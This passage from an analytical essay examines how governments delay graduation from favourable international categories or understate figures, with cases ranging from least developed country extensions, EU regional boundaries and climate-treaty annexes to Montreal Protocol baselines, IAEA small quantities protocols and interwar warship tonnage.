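| Vanuatu | Assembly, 1997 | Open-ended | Need for a measure of vulnerability | |
| | Assembly, 2013 | 1 year | None given | |
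| | Assembly, 2015 | 3 years | Cyclone | Left in 2020 |
| Equatorial Guinea | Assembly, 2013 | 6 months, after four years without a decision | None given | Left in 2017 |
| Angola | Assembly, 2016 | 2 years | None given | |
| | Assembly, 2021 | 3 years | Pandemic | |
| | Assembly, 2023 | Open-ended | Income had fallen below the special threshold | Still an LDC |
| Bhutan | Assembly, 2018 | 2 years | End of its national development plan | Left in 2023 |
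| São Tomé and Príncipe | Assembly, 2018 | 3 years | Domestic reforms and its national plan | Left in 2024 |
| Solomon Islands | Assembly, 2018 | 3 years | None given | |
| | Assembly, 2023 | 3 years | Shocks that disrupted preparations | Due in 2027 |
| Tuvalu | Council, five times from 2013 to 2024 | Open-ended | Pandemic (2021) | Still an LDC |
| Kiribati | Council, 2018, 2021 and 2024 | Open-ended | Pandemic (2021) | Still an LDC |
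| Nepal | Committee, 2018 | 3 years | Earthquake, among others | |
| Bangladesh, Laos, Nepal | Assembly, 2021 | 2 years | Pandemic | Laos left in 2026 |
| Bangladesh, Nepal | Assembly, 2026 | 3 years | External shocks; for Bangladesh also its political transition | Due in 2029 |

The committee has also deferred countries' graduation on its own judgement. It deferred Timor-Leste in 2018 and 2021, and by 2024 the country no longer met the criteria. In 2024 it deferred Myanmar and Comoros because it doubted that their progress would last.

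Nine countries have left the least developed country category. Only Botswana and, most recently, Cabo Verde in 2007 did so after the standard three years of preparation. The UN Secretary-General's report *Implementation, effectiveness and added value of smooth transition measures and graduation support* (2024) acknowledges that "exceptions have become the norm". Bhutan's whole exit process took eight years and nine months, the fastest since Botswana's.

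The five extensions before 2026 were all for three years, whether the cause was a tsunami, a pandemic or a lack of public consultation. The length evidently follows custom more than any estimate of the damage. This makes requesting an extension more attractive to a government than tampering with statistics, since it can expect three years if the request is granted and risks little by asking.

### Shocks and reluctance

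Samoa is the clearest case. A tsunami struck in September 2009, about fifteen months before its planned exit, and the Assembly granted a delay the following year.

The committee recommended the Maldives for graduation in 2000, but the Council put off a decision four years running. The Assembly took note of the recommendation on 20 December 2004. Six days later the Indian Ocean tsunami hit the islands and did damage worth more than half of the country's GDP. The tsunami fully explains the delay that the Assembly granted in 2005, but the Council's earlier postponements must have had other causes.

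Angola had qualified for graduation on income alone, while falling short on human assets and vulnerability, so its income had to stay above a much higher threshold than other countries face. Khatun attributes an earlier delay partly to strong diplomatic backing. That may have helped, but by 2023 Angola's income had fallen below the threshold, and it was no longer eligible to graduate under the committee's own rules. If Angola meets the criteria at a later review, the committee will start the process again from the first stage.

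Bhutan and São Tomé and Príncipe asked for graduation dates that suited their national plans, without claiming a disaster, and both graduated on time. The Solomon Islands also received three extra years at the outset, then three more after disasters and civil unrest. The committee accepted that these shocks had prevented the consultations needed for a transition plan. This claim is harder to check than one of storm damage, because a government partly controls how quickly it consults.

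Bangladesh suffered real shocks, but it already wanted to delay graduation. Its score on the vulnerability index worsened only slightly between the 2024 review and the 2026 assessment, from 21.9 to 23.7, and the lobbying began before the war in Iran. Its government would probably have asked for a delay even without the war, though the committee might then have been less willing to agree.

The official reasons are generally weak evidence of motive because only some reasons count under the procedure, so a government that mainly wants to keep its tariff preferences has to describe a crisis. The Nepali official's remarks are more informative, since neither pressure from business nor another country's request counts as a crisis. eKantipur's *Nepal asks for 3 more years to upgrade to developing country status* (2026) reports the harsher view that repeated postponements have left Nepal's economy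 weak and unprepared.

### Why a threshold can be a poor test of vulnerability

Reluctant governments also have a serious argument that an income threshold ignores vulnerability to disasters. Suppose two countries each have an income of $1,400 per head. In its worst year of the decade, one loses 2 percent of its output and the other loses 60 percent to a cyclone. Both fall on the same side of the threshold, although only the first could safely do without help.

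The LDC rules include a vulnerability index for this reason, but a country can graduate without passing it. Seven of the 15 countries that met the criteria in 2024 passed on income and human assets but failed on vulnerability. According to the Secretary-General's report, most countries remain very vulnerable when they graduate. In a paper for the committee's policy review series, Cortez (2019) shows that four of the five countries that had graduated by 2018 still failed the vulnerability test that year.

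The argument is strongest for Tuvalu, a group of low atolls with about 10,000 people. Its average income is well above the threshold, but it is still exposed to rising seas. It exports almost nothing, so trade preferences matter little. Graduation would, however, end its access to the climate fund reserved for LDCs, which Cortez describes as a main concern for small island states. It would then have to compete for other climate money against countries with much larger administrations.

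In 1997 the committee recommended that Vanuatu graduate immediately. Vanuatu objected, and the Assembly decided to wait until the committee had examined a measure of vulnerability. In 2000, under revised criteria, the committee found that Vanuatu met only the income test and withdrew its recommendation. Vanuatu's objection was therefore correct, even if it was also a way to keep benefits. Cortez credits resistance by LDCs with helping to bring about the vulnerability index, formal consultations with governments and studies of what each country would lose.

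The usual reply is that graduates have coped, since none has returned to the category and the Secretary-General found in 2024 that all seven countries that had left by then still met the graduation criteria. This is reassuring, but most of them left only after long delays, so their record does not show that they could have left earlier without harm. It is also weak evidence of how well they would survive a disaster, because a country can meet the criteria while failing the vulnerability test.

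Vulnerable countries need insurance and climate finance, but these need not depend on LDC status. The committee proposed something similar in 2018, when it recommended that Kiribati and Tuvalu graduate and join a new category for countries extremely vulnerable to climate change. The Council declined to create the category and postponed both graduations. Small island states have good reason to keep LDC status as long as it gives them access to funds that no other status does.

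Bangladesh can't rely on the argument in the same way, because it passes the vulnerability test comfortably. It could say that the index averages eight indicators, so better scores on the others hide its dependence on clothing exports. The index also measures present conditions, so it can't capture the shock Bangladesh fears most, which is graduation itself. But unless its exports change, Bangladesh will be able to make the same case in 2029, and duty-free access reduces the pressure on its exporters to change. The committee gave much the same reason for preferring a shorter extension.

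### Missing income data on the DAC list

Eligibility for official aid depends mainly on a single figure, gross national income (GNI) per person, which the smallest places on the DAC list may not have. The Cook Islands, a self-governing country linked to New Zealand, had no GNI series, so the DAC could not apply its income test properly. It gave the islands time to compile the figures, which they did, and they left the list in 2020.

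A government that stays eligible while its figures are missing has a reason to compile them slowly. The Cook Islands nonetheless finished the work and lost their eligibility as a result. Their population is very small, so a shortage of statisticians explains the earlier lack of figures at least as well as deliberate delay does.

Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, has fewer than 5,000 residents. The DAC will not decide whether to remove Montserrat from its list of aid recipients until reliable GNI data are available. The United Kingdom, the territory's main donor, sits on the committee and can count its spending there as official aid only while Montserrat remains listed. Montserrat and the United Kingdom therefore both have a reason to tolerate the missing data, though this does not prove that either has delayed them.

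Reliable data are hard to get for so few people. A hypothetical territory with 4,500 residents and a GNI of $63 million would have a GNI of $14,000 a head, just above the World Bank's high-income threshold of $13,845 for 2022 incomes. If statisticians missed $1 million of income, perhaps the profits of one hotel, the figure would fall below the threshold, to $13,778. Counting 60 people who had moved away would also put it below the threshold, at $13,816. In a country of 20 million people, it would take an error of more than $4 billion to change the average by as much as missing that one hotel's profits would.

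The DAC moved its next review of the list from 2026 to 2027, which gave Nauru and Palau more time without any dispute over their data. For small economies that depend on a few sources of revenue, a year's delay can determine whether the review follows a good year or a bad one.

The DAC is also reviewing the criteria. Small island states have long argued that donors should consider vulnerability as well as income, and in 2024 the General Assembly endorsed an index that measures it. The Center for Global Development has objected to looser criteria. Aid budgets are limited, and money that goes to a high-income island is not available to a country with a tenth of its income. A longer list also benefits donors, because it makes it easier for them to meet their aid targets with spending they already want to do.

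However, most donors have no other budget from which to help a rich but fragile country after a hurricane. The DAC's rule for putting countries back on the list solves part of that problem, but it applies only after income has fallen, and rebuilding after a disaster can temporarily raise measured income. A looser threshold would not remove the motive to stay below it, because different countries would then be close to it.

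### Redrawn regions in the European Union

Governments can sometimes keep a benefit by changing the area that is measured. The EU gives its most generous regional funding to regions whose GDP per head is below 75 percent of the EU average. Until 1999 all of Ireland counted as one region, and rapid growth in the 1990s raised its GDP per head above the threshold.

The Irish government divided the country into two regions. The Border, Midland and Western region, with about a quarter of the population, was still poor enough to keep full funding for 2000 to 2006. The Southern and Eastern region, which included Dublin, received smaller transitional payments. The government had wanted to put Clare and Kerry in the poorer region, but Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, objected, and the two counties stayed in the richer one.

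For example, a hypothetical region of 4 million people with a GDP per head of 84 percent of the EU average would not qualify. Splitting it into a part with 3 million people at 90 percent and a part with 1 million at 66 percent would leave the overall average unchanged, but a quarter of the population would now live in a region that qualifies. An exporting country could do much the same by splitting a product across American tariff lines.

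The government managed its statistics by drawing a new boundary, without falsifying any figures. The change arguably made the statistics more useful, since the national average had hidden the poverty of the west. But the motive was clear, because the government drew the boundary just as the whole country was about to lose its full funding.

Poland did something similar in 2018, when it separated Warsaw and its surroundings from the rest of the Mazowieckie region. For 2021 to 2027 the EU classed the Warsaw area as more developed and the remainder as less developed, which entitled the remainder to more support. Poland also had an ordinary statistical reason for the split, because Mazowieckie had more than 5 million people and EU rules normally cap regions of this type at 3 million. Since 2003 EU law has normally allowed changes to the regional map only once every three years, so a government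 can no longer redraw a region as soon as it receives an unfavourable figure.

### How often governments delay graduation

By the end of 2023 the Assembly had approved the graduation of 13 LDCs. Seven of them later requested and obtained an extension: the Maldives, Samoa, Vanuatu, Angola, the Solomon Islands, Bangladesh and Nepal. At least three of these extensions followed natural disasters, so the count does not measure how often governments delay graduation to keep their benefits.

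It also leaves out requests that governments considered and dropped, as Bangladesh's interim government did in 2025, and any that diplomats discouraged in private. No comparable count exists for the DAC list or the EU's regions, only a few examples that became well known because the motive or method was unusual. For the regions, researchers could improve on these examples by listing every boundary change since 2003 and checking whether changes that created a newly eligible region were more common than chance would suggest.

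These records show what governments stood to lose, whom they had to persuade and which methods worked, but they reveal much less about understating. A government that asks for a deferral, builds a GNI series or redraws a region has to deal with an international body, which keeps minutes. If a government had quietly reported a low income to stay below IDA's cutoff, it would not have needed to ask anyone, so the case would not appear in these records.

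## Environmental treaties: fixed lists, consumption limits and baselines

The 1992 UN climate convention put Türkiye on a list of developed countries, and Türkiye has tried to leave that list since the 1990s. The convention's lists, called annexes, have no income test, so Türkiye has had to persuade the other parties to move it. The Montreal Protocol groups countries partly by the consumption they report, and several countries changed group after reporting new figures.

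### Türkiye's attempts to leave the annexes

Because Türkiye belonged to the OECD, the drafters of the UN climate convention listed it in both Annex I and Annex II. Annex I is for developed countries, and those in Annex II must also pay towards climate action in developing countries. Azerbaijan and Pakistan proposed removing Türkiye from both. The parties discussed the proposal at their 1997 conference but could not agree, and then deferred it from one meeting to the next, according to the convention's secretariat (UNFCCC, 2001).

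In 2001 the parties to the UN climate convention removed Türkiye from Annex II and left it in Annex I, while recognising that its situation differed from that of other Annex I countries. This meant Türkiye would not have to fund climate action in developing countries, and it joined the convention in 2004. But it still lacked the access to climate funding and technology that developing countries have.

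Türkiye then put pressure on the other parties by signing the 2015 Paris Agreement but not ratifying it for five years. *A Statement of the Presidency on the Republic of Turkey's Position* (2020) blamed the delay on the country's "unfair status". A country about to lose cheap loans cannot apply similar pressure, because the lender does not need its signature.

In April 2021 Türkiye formally asked to leave Annex I. UNFCCC's *Proposal from Turkey to amend the list of Parties* (2021) reproduces its case:

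- In the early 1990s Türkiye emitted 3.88 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person, the least of 36 Annex I countries, whose average was 14.37 tonnes.
- The World Bank and the OECD treat it as a developing country, and so does the Montreal Protocol.
- Nine members of the G20 are outside Annex I, as are half of the world's ten largest emitters.

The comparison with other large emitters shows that the list is out of date, but adding those countries could correct it without removing Türkiye. The emissions figure is also old, and Türkiye's total emissions have more than doubled since 1990. Türkiye's strongest argument is that other treaties and lenders class it as developing. It said openly that it wanted better access to climate finance and promised not to seek the funds reserved for the poorest and most vulnerable countries.

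The request was still pending later that year, when Türkiye ratified the Paris Agreement "as a developing country". Its chief negotiator said the annexes did not reflect countries' current levels of development, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Turkey criticizes categorization of countries at climate talks*.

Five years later Türkiye hosted the UN climate conference in Antalya, and the annexes do not seem to have been a major issue there. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) has no heading for them among 18 topics from the formal negotiations, which ended without an overall political agreement. Türkiye did sign agreements covering more than $26 billion of investment and financing, including about $15 billion under a memorandum with China and $5.1 billion from development banks, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. A memorandum is a weak commitment,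 but these deals suggest that Annex I status disadvantages Türkiye less than its long campaign implies.

### Rich countries outside the annexes

South Korea, Singapore, Israel and the Gulf monarchies have never been in Annex I, although the World Bank classes all of them as high-income. South Korea is much richer than Türkiye but can acknowledge its wealth without risk, because the other parties cannot add a country to the list without its approval. Malta and Cyprus joined Annex I at their own request after they entered the European Union. It is evidently easier for a country to take on heavier duties than to reduce the ones it has.

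Developing countries defend the division mainly on historical grounds. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so today's warming depends on total emissions since countries industrialised. Annex II countries produced a large part of that total while they grew rich, so developing countries argue that these richer countries should cut emissions first and pay most.

The usual reply is that current emissions matter more for future warming. China now emits more carbon dioxide than the United States and the European Union combined, and no plan to limit warming can work without large cuts in countries outside Annex I.

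The historical argument is a good reason for rich countries to pay, but a weaker reason to keep a list from 1992. Suppose one country had emitted 50 billion tonnes by 1992 and has emitted 1 billion a year since, while another had emitted 10 billion and has emitted 3 billion a year since. By 2026 their totals would be 84 billion and 112 billion tonnes, so the second country would have the greater historical responsibility. The argument is also much stronger for India than for Qatar, whose emissions per person have been very high for decades.

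In 2024 this disagreement dominated the climate conference in Baku, where governments had to agree on a new finance target. Developed countries wanted China and the Gulf states to contribute, and Switzerland and Canada proposed criteria based on income and emissions. The decision set a target of $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries taking the lead. It encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily and affirmed that doing so would not affect their status.

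Unlike the annexes, the Swiss and Canadian criteria would have given governments a reason to hold down or dispute their figures. The voluntary arrangement avoids this problem but lets a rich country pay nothing. The argument continued in Antalya, where many developing countries complained about the finance provisions of the failed agreement (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*).

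### How countries changed group under the Montreal Protocol

To receive the later deadlines in Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, a country had to be accepted by the other parties as a developing country and consume less than 0.3 kg of CFCs and halons per person per year. Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports. The parties never adopted criteria for developing-country status and chose to judge each application separately, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/7* records.

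The consumption limit left small countries little margin for error. For a country of 500,000 people, the limit was 150 tonnes a year, so miscounting one 20-tonne shipment changed its figure by 0.04 kg per person. South Korea, with about 44 million people, could consume roughly 13,000 tonnes a year.

In 1991 the treaty's secretariat reported that five developing countries, including Jordan, were above the limit. Jordan protested that its earlier figures were wrong. The parties gave it time to correct them and then admitted it to Article 5 based on the revised data. Bahrain also corrected its figures, and Malta sent in data it had not previously reported.

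The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Issues Relating to the Reclassification of Developing Country Parties* (1993) lists nine developing countries that were then outside Article 5. Together they owed the treaty's fund about $2.5 million for 1993. If they moved into Article 5, they could stop paying and ask for help instead. The fund estimated that their phase-out would cost $450 million, plus $186 million to close South Korea's factories.

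The rules would also have brought some of them below the limit without any revision of the data. Countries outside Article 5 had to give up halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996. As they did so, their consumption would fall below 0.3 kg, and any country that reached that level before 1999 could claim the later deadlines. The secretariat worried that countries might cut their consumption to just below the limit and then stop, since a real cut would have entitled them to go on consuming.

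The secretariat advised the parties not to let a country gain from correcting its data, and to treat Jordan as the last exception. In 1994 the parties largely agreed. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*, a country may correct its figures for a given year if it explains the change, but the correction cannot change its classification for that year. The parties also urged countries that moved into Article 5 later not to ask the fund to pay for their national programmes. This removed most of the financial benefit of Article 5 status for those countries, leaving extra time to comply as the main benefit.

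Brunei revised its 1994 consumption to a figure below the limit and reported another low figure for 1995. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/33*, the parties noted both figures but reclassified Brunei only from 1995, based on that year's data. A false revision of the 1994 figure would therefore have gained Brunei nothing.

UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Definitions and classification* lists the formal decisions on countries' status. The main changes were these:

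| Country | Year of decision | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 1991 | Into Article 5 | Its correction of earlier data |
| Bahrain, Malta | 1993 | Into Article 5, from 1991 | Their data for 1991 |
| Brunei | 1997 | Into Article 5, from 1995 | Its data for 1995 |
| South Africa | 1997 | Accepted as a developing country | Status in other bodies and low consumption |
| Kyrgyzstan | 2000 | Accepted as a developing country | Economic difficulties, World Bank status and low consumption |
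| Georgia, Moldova, Armenia, Turkmenistan | 1996–2004 | Accepted as developing countries | Their applications |
| Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania, Croatia | 2000–2013 | Out of the developing-country group | Their own requests |

In return, South Africa, which had already met the developed countries' deadlines, had to promise not to go back to the substances it had given up or ask for money to meet those earlier commitments, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/27* records.

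All five countries that left Article 5 were joining the European Union or had recently joined. EU law already required a faster phase-out than the Protocol did, so they gave up very little by leaving. None of them left because its consumption rose above the limit. South Korea, Singapore, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were outside Article 5 in 1993, but later moved in and are still there.

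The consumption test cannot make them leave now either, because it counts only CFCs and halons, which every country has since had to phase out. A country could use large quantities of newer refrigerants and its counted consumption would still be near zero.

In 2023 the United States proposed that the parties reclassify China as a developed country because of its economic growth. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 October 2023* (2023) notes that no country had previously tried to reclassify another. Russia and Brazil replied that a country must nominate itself, and Bahrain said that every earlier decision had rested on consumption. Bahrain overstated this, since the parties had let five countries leave Article 5 simply because they asked. The proposal still failed, and China remains in Article 5.

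### When a high figure pays

The incentive reverses when a treaty sets future limits as a percentage of past consumption, called the baseline. A country with a higher baseline is then allowed to consume more for decades.

The Montreal Protocol's original rules gave developing countries reasons both to overstate and to understate their consumption. An Article 5 country's later CFC limits were based on its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or on 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. A government therefore gained by reporting more, but only up to the level at which it would lose its Article 5 status. Most developing countries consumed far less than 0.3 kg per person, so they only had a reason to report more.

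The Kigali Amendment of 2016 uses baselines to reduce hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced CFCs and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. According to a table by an industry body, EFCTC's *Kigali Amendment*, most developing countries have the baseline

B = (H₂₀₂₀ + H₂₀₂₁ + H₂₀₂₂) ÷ 3 + 0.65 × K

H is the country's HFC consumption in each year, measured by its warming effect, and K is the country's baseline for HCFCs, an older group of refrigerants. If a country consumes 10 million tonnes of HFCs a year and K is 4 million, its baseline is 12.6 million tonnes. If it imports and stores an extra million tonnes in each of the three years, the baseline rises to 13.6 million.

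| Period | Limit as share of baseline | Limit with baseline of 12.6m | Limit with baseline of 13.6m | Extra allowance over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 100% | 12.6m | 13.6m | 5.0m |
| 2029–2034 | 90% | 11.3m | 12.2m | 5.4m |
| 2035–2039 | 70% | 8.8m | 9.5m | 3.5m |
| 2040–2044 | 50% | 6.3m | 6.8m | 2.5m |

The country gains the right to consume another 16.4 million tonnes by 2044 by importing 3 million tonnes early. It can also use what it stored. A government could get the same allowance by reporting the extra imports without buying them, though other countries' export records might expose the false report.

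The gain depends on how fast demand grows. If this country's consumption grew by 5 percent a year from 2021, it would exceed the limit based on honest reporting in 2026 and the higher limit in 2028. If consumption stayed at 10 million tonnes, neither limit would restrict it until 2035.

Developed countries had much less opportunity to do this, because their baseline years, 2011 to 2013, had passed before governments signed the amendment. China and most other developing countries had more than three years' notice of theirs. India, Pakistan and several Gulf states had seven years' notice, because their baseline is 2024 to 2026. Governments understood that the choice of years mattered. Down To Earth's *MOP 28* describes how negotiators reduced five proposals for the developing countries' baselines to two.

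There is no good evidence that any government inflated its HFC baseline. The recorded complaints are that baselines are too low, because the pandemic cut consumption in the years used to calculate them. Cuba, Mozambique, Grenada and Kenya pressed for help for the affected countries, and in 2023 the parties addressed the matter in UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/16*. EIA (2025), an environmental group that investigates illegal trade, found in December that 14 of 122 countries had reported HFC consumption above their baseline. Low baselines could explain some of these cases, but so could fast growth or weak import controls.

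The other 108 countries are not proof of baseline inflation either, because the HCFC allowance puts even an honest country in the example about 21 percent below its limit at the start. A better sign would be imports that rose sharply in the baseline years and fell right after. The countries with the later baseline will soon provide a cleaner test, since the pandemic did not affect their figures.

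Companies have responded to a similar incentive. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that Russian chemical plants earning carbon credits for destroying waste gases had produced far more of those gases once they could earn credits for the increase. However, the plants were paid at once, while the benefit of an inflated baseline may go to a later government.

### What air measurements found in eastern China

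Scientists can check reported use of some chemicals without the reporting government's help. CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, lasts in the air for about 50 years on average. The atmosphere holds roughly 5.5 million tonnes of it, so about 110,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by only 55,000 tonnes in a year, factories, old foam and old equipment must have released about 55,000 tonnes over the same period.

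In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric chemist at the US agency NOAA, reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. They estimated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes after 2012, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

To find the source, researchers used stations downwind of China, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind carries polluted air to a station, the concentration jumps, and a weather model can trace the air's path. A team led by Matthew Rigby estimated in 2019 that eastern China had emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase made up at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise and came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

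EIA's *Investing in the Montreal Protocol* says that after illegal production and use were discovered in 2018, the parties quickly commissioned studies of the treaty's weaknesses. China also stepped up enforcement. A team led by Sunyoung Park found that by 2019 emissions from China's eastern provinces had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes, below the 2008–2012 average.

This was a breach of a ban and had nothing to do with avoiding graduation. The 7,000 tonnes amounted to 0.005 kg for each of China's 1.4 billion people, far below the 0.3 kg limit. The Chinese government may not have known what illegal factories were making, so it isn't clear that it understated anything. The case is relevant here because outsiders used measurements from stations in other countries to find a large error in the official figures.

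The extra CFC-11 emissions had gone on for about five years before anyone published the finding. Detecting them also depended on where they came from, because Gosan receives little air from western China. Results from such measurements can be much less clear. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* used measurements from Gosan to study HCFC-141b, which replaced CFC-11 in foam. The best estimate was that eastern China accounted for about a third of the global increase, but the true share could have been anywhere from none to all of it.

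For HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants, the treaty's technical panel found a considerable gap between the emissions that countries report and the amount in the air. A gap in the global total shows that some reported figures are wrong, but scientists can't tell which country's without a station downwind of it, and many industrial regions have none.

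## Arms control: cases where capability brought heavier duties

In aid and trade, a state hides wealth to keep a benefit, whereas in arms control it hides capability to escape a limit or an inspection. Military rivals spy on each other because an understated weapon threatens them directly, while aid donors rarely spy to check whether a poor country is richer than it claims. This raises the chance of exposure in arms control, but the gain from cheating can also be larger, since a military advantage may matter more to a government than a cheap loan. However, a state that wants to deter its enemies may prefer to look stronger than it is.

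### The small quantities protocol

The closest parallel to graduation is the small quantities protocol, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed in 1971 for states with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. The protocol suspends most of the detailed reporting and inspection duties in a state's safeguards agreement until the state passes either of two thresholds.

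One threshold is a quantity. Saudi Arabia's agreement, which the IAEA publishes, sets it at ten tonnes of natural uranium, twenty tonnes of thorium or one kilogram of "special fissionable material", meaning plutonium and enriched uranium. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium counts for less, depending on its enrichment e, the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction:

counted weight = weight × e, if e is 20 percent or more

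counted weight = weight × 5e², if e is lower but above the natural level

A state could therefore hold 5 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent, or 125 kg enriched to 4 percent, roughly the level power reactors use.

The other threshold is any nuclear material in a facility, such as a reactor or a fuel plant. Under the original text, a state had to notify the agency six months before the material arrived, so it could build an entire reactor and keep its light duties until it was ready to load the fuel.

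The original protocol also suspended the state's initial report on its nuclear material and the agency's right to verify it. In 2003 the agency warned that it had "only very limited means" of checking states with this protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Seeks Strengthened Safeguards*. A state that had secretly crossed a threshold could keep its status by saying nothing, and that status kept out the inspectors who might have noticed. Proposals for verifying AI would also have to avoid this flaw.

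In September 2005 the agency's Board of Governors called the protocol a weakness and changed its standard text, according to the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006). The new version requires an initial report, allows inspections and excludes any state that has decided to build a facility. This makes the threshold harder to cross unseen, because satellites can spot a construction site but not a few kilograms of uranium. States with the old text could keep it until they agreed to a change.

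### Saudi Arabia's protocol

Saudi Arabia joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1988 but still had no safeguards agreement at the start of 2005. On 9 March that year it authorised the signing of an agreement and a small quantities protocol, according to Business Recorder's *Saudi Arabia ready to sign key nuclear safeguards pacts* (2005). The head of the IAEA had criticised the protocol a month earlier. Fox News' *IAEA exempts Saudis from nuke inspections* reported that Western governments pressed the Saudis to accept some monitoring anyway, and that the Saudis refused.

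Saudi Arabia signed the protocol on 16 June 2005, three months before the Board closed the old text to new applicants. It appears to have qualified, although the timing looks opportunistic. The kingdom said it had no reactors or nuclear material, and IAEA officials saw no reason to doubt this, according to The New York Sun's *Nuclear Watchdog Exempts Saudis From Inspection*. The protocol took effect on 13 January 2009.

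In November 2018 Saudi Arabia announced that it had broken ground on its first reactor, a small 100-kilowatt research installation that it expected to finish by the end of 2019 (Hibbs (2018)). The decision to build would have ended the country's exemption under the revised text, but the old text still applied, so the exemption remained. However, Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, said that Riyadh had disclosed its plans in 2014 and that there was nothing secret about the reactor, according to The News International's *IAEA asks Saudi Arabia for safeguards on first nuclear reactor*.

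The strongest suspicion of concealment dates from 2020. *The Status of the Front End of Saudi Arabia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Stewart, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) describes press reports of a uranium mill near al-Ula and a possible conversion plant near Riyadh. A mill turns ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which a conversion plant turns into a form suitable for enrichment or fuel.

The difference matters because even full safeguards do not cover mining and ore processing, so Saudi Arabia had no duty to admit inspectors to the mill, if it existed. A working conversion plant would have been much more serious, since nuclear material inside it would have ended the exemption, but no public evidence establishes that there was one. According to VCDNP's *The Problem with the Saudi Nuclear Program*, Noah Mayhew, one of the researchers who assessed the reports, argued that the real problem was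 the outdated protocol.

By September 2020 the IAEA was in talks with Riyadh as part of a wider effort to persuade 31 states to upgrade or give up the old text of their protocols, according to Israel Hayom's *IAEA in wide ranging talks with Saudi Arabia on tougher nuclear checks* (2020). On 25 September 2023, the Saudi energy minister announced that the kingdom would rescind its protocol. It filed the request in July 2024, according to USAGM, the parent body of Voice of America. Full safeguards replaced the protocol on 31 December 2024, as the IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2024) confirms.

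The public record shows that Saudi Arabia delayed taking on heavier duties, but not that it concealed anything. It kept its lighter duties for six years after it started building a reactor, as the old text of the protocol allowed. The reactor was years late, which prolonged the exemption, but nuclear projects are often late and nothing suggests that the government held back the fuel to prolong it. The government gave up the protocol before the rules required it to, since the reactor still had no fuel in September 2024.

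By then Saudi Arabia had something to gain from heavier duties. The Washington Institute's *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections* interprets the 2023 announcement as a concession in talks over normal relations with Israel. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States reached an agreement with Riyadh in July 2026 that would let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. Ghana's higher GDP figure had similarly helped it appeal to lenders while weakening its claim to cheap loans.

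Saudi Arabia has still not accepted the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared locations at short notice. In November 2026 the IAEA's Board approved an American-Saudi text that allows visits with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site. But it covers only declared sites, Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief* reported, so it would do little to help inspectors find a plant the government had not declared.

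Other states kept the old protocol without any obvious motive for concealment. It once applied to places such as Vatican City, which probably delayed only because nobody made the paperwork a priority. Thirteen states still had it in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency now refuses to draw any safeguards conclusion about these states, which gives an honest government a reason to upgrade.

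### Warships heavier than their declared tonnage

The naval treaties between the world wars provide clearer evidence of understating. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited new cruisers to 10,000 tons and new battleships to 35,000. These limits applied to "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but without fuel. Each navy reported its own figures, and the treaty did not provide for inspectors.

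| Ship | Declared tons | Actual tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gorizia*, Italian cruiser | 10,000 | 11,712 | 17% |
| *Mogami*, Japanese cruiser | 8,500 | 9,500 as designed, about 11,200 as built | 12%, then 32% |
| *Bismarck*, German battleship | 35,000 | About 41,700 | 19% |

Rivals discovered *Gorizia*'s excess weight by accident. In August 1936, nearly five years after the ship entered service, an aviation fuel explosion damaged its bow and it went to Gibraltar for repairs. There, British experts could examine the hull in dock and work out that the ship was too heavy. This was hard to judge from a distance because the extra 1,700 tons would have lowered a ship of that size by only about 60 centimetres, while filling it with fuel and water lowered it by nearly a metre.

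Britain does not seem to have protested publicly. It would have gained little by doing so, because Japan had already given notice that it was leaving the treaty and the limits expired at the end of the year.

Japan had another reason to understate *Mogami*'s weight. The London treaty of 1930 capped the total tonnage of each navy's cruisers, so every ton left off one ship's declared weight could go toward another ship. British designers rightly doubted that anyone could fit fifteen six-inch guns on 8,500 tons, and the lightly built hull soon needed strengthening. Britain and the United States responded with large, heavily gunned cruisers. They could count *Mogami*'s guns in photographs, so they could react without first settling the argument over its tonnage.

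Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty but had accepted similar limits in agreements with Britain. It reported *Bismarck* to London as a 35,000-ton ship. Despite years of worried attention, the British learned the true size only during the war, too late to affect the treaty.

The Japanese design was already 1,000 tons over the declared figure. Some of the excess may have been unplanned, since ships often turn out heavier than their designers intended. But a navy that weighs a finished ship knows when its original estimate is wrong, and it is understating the ship's weight if it still reports the old number.

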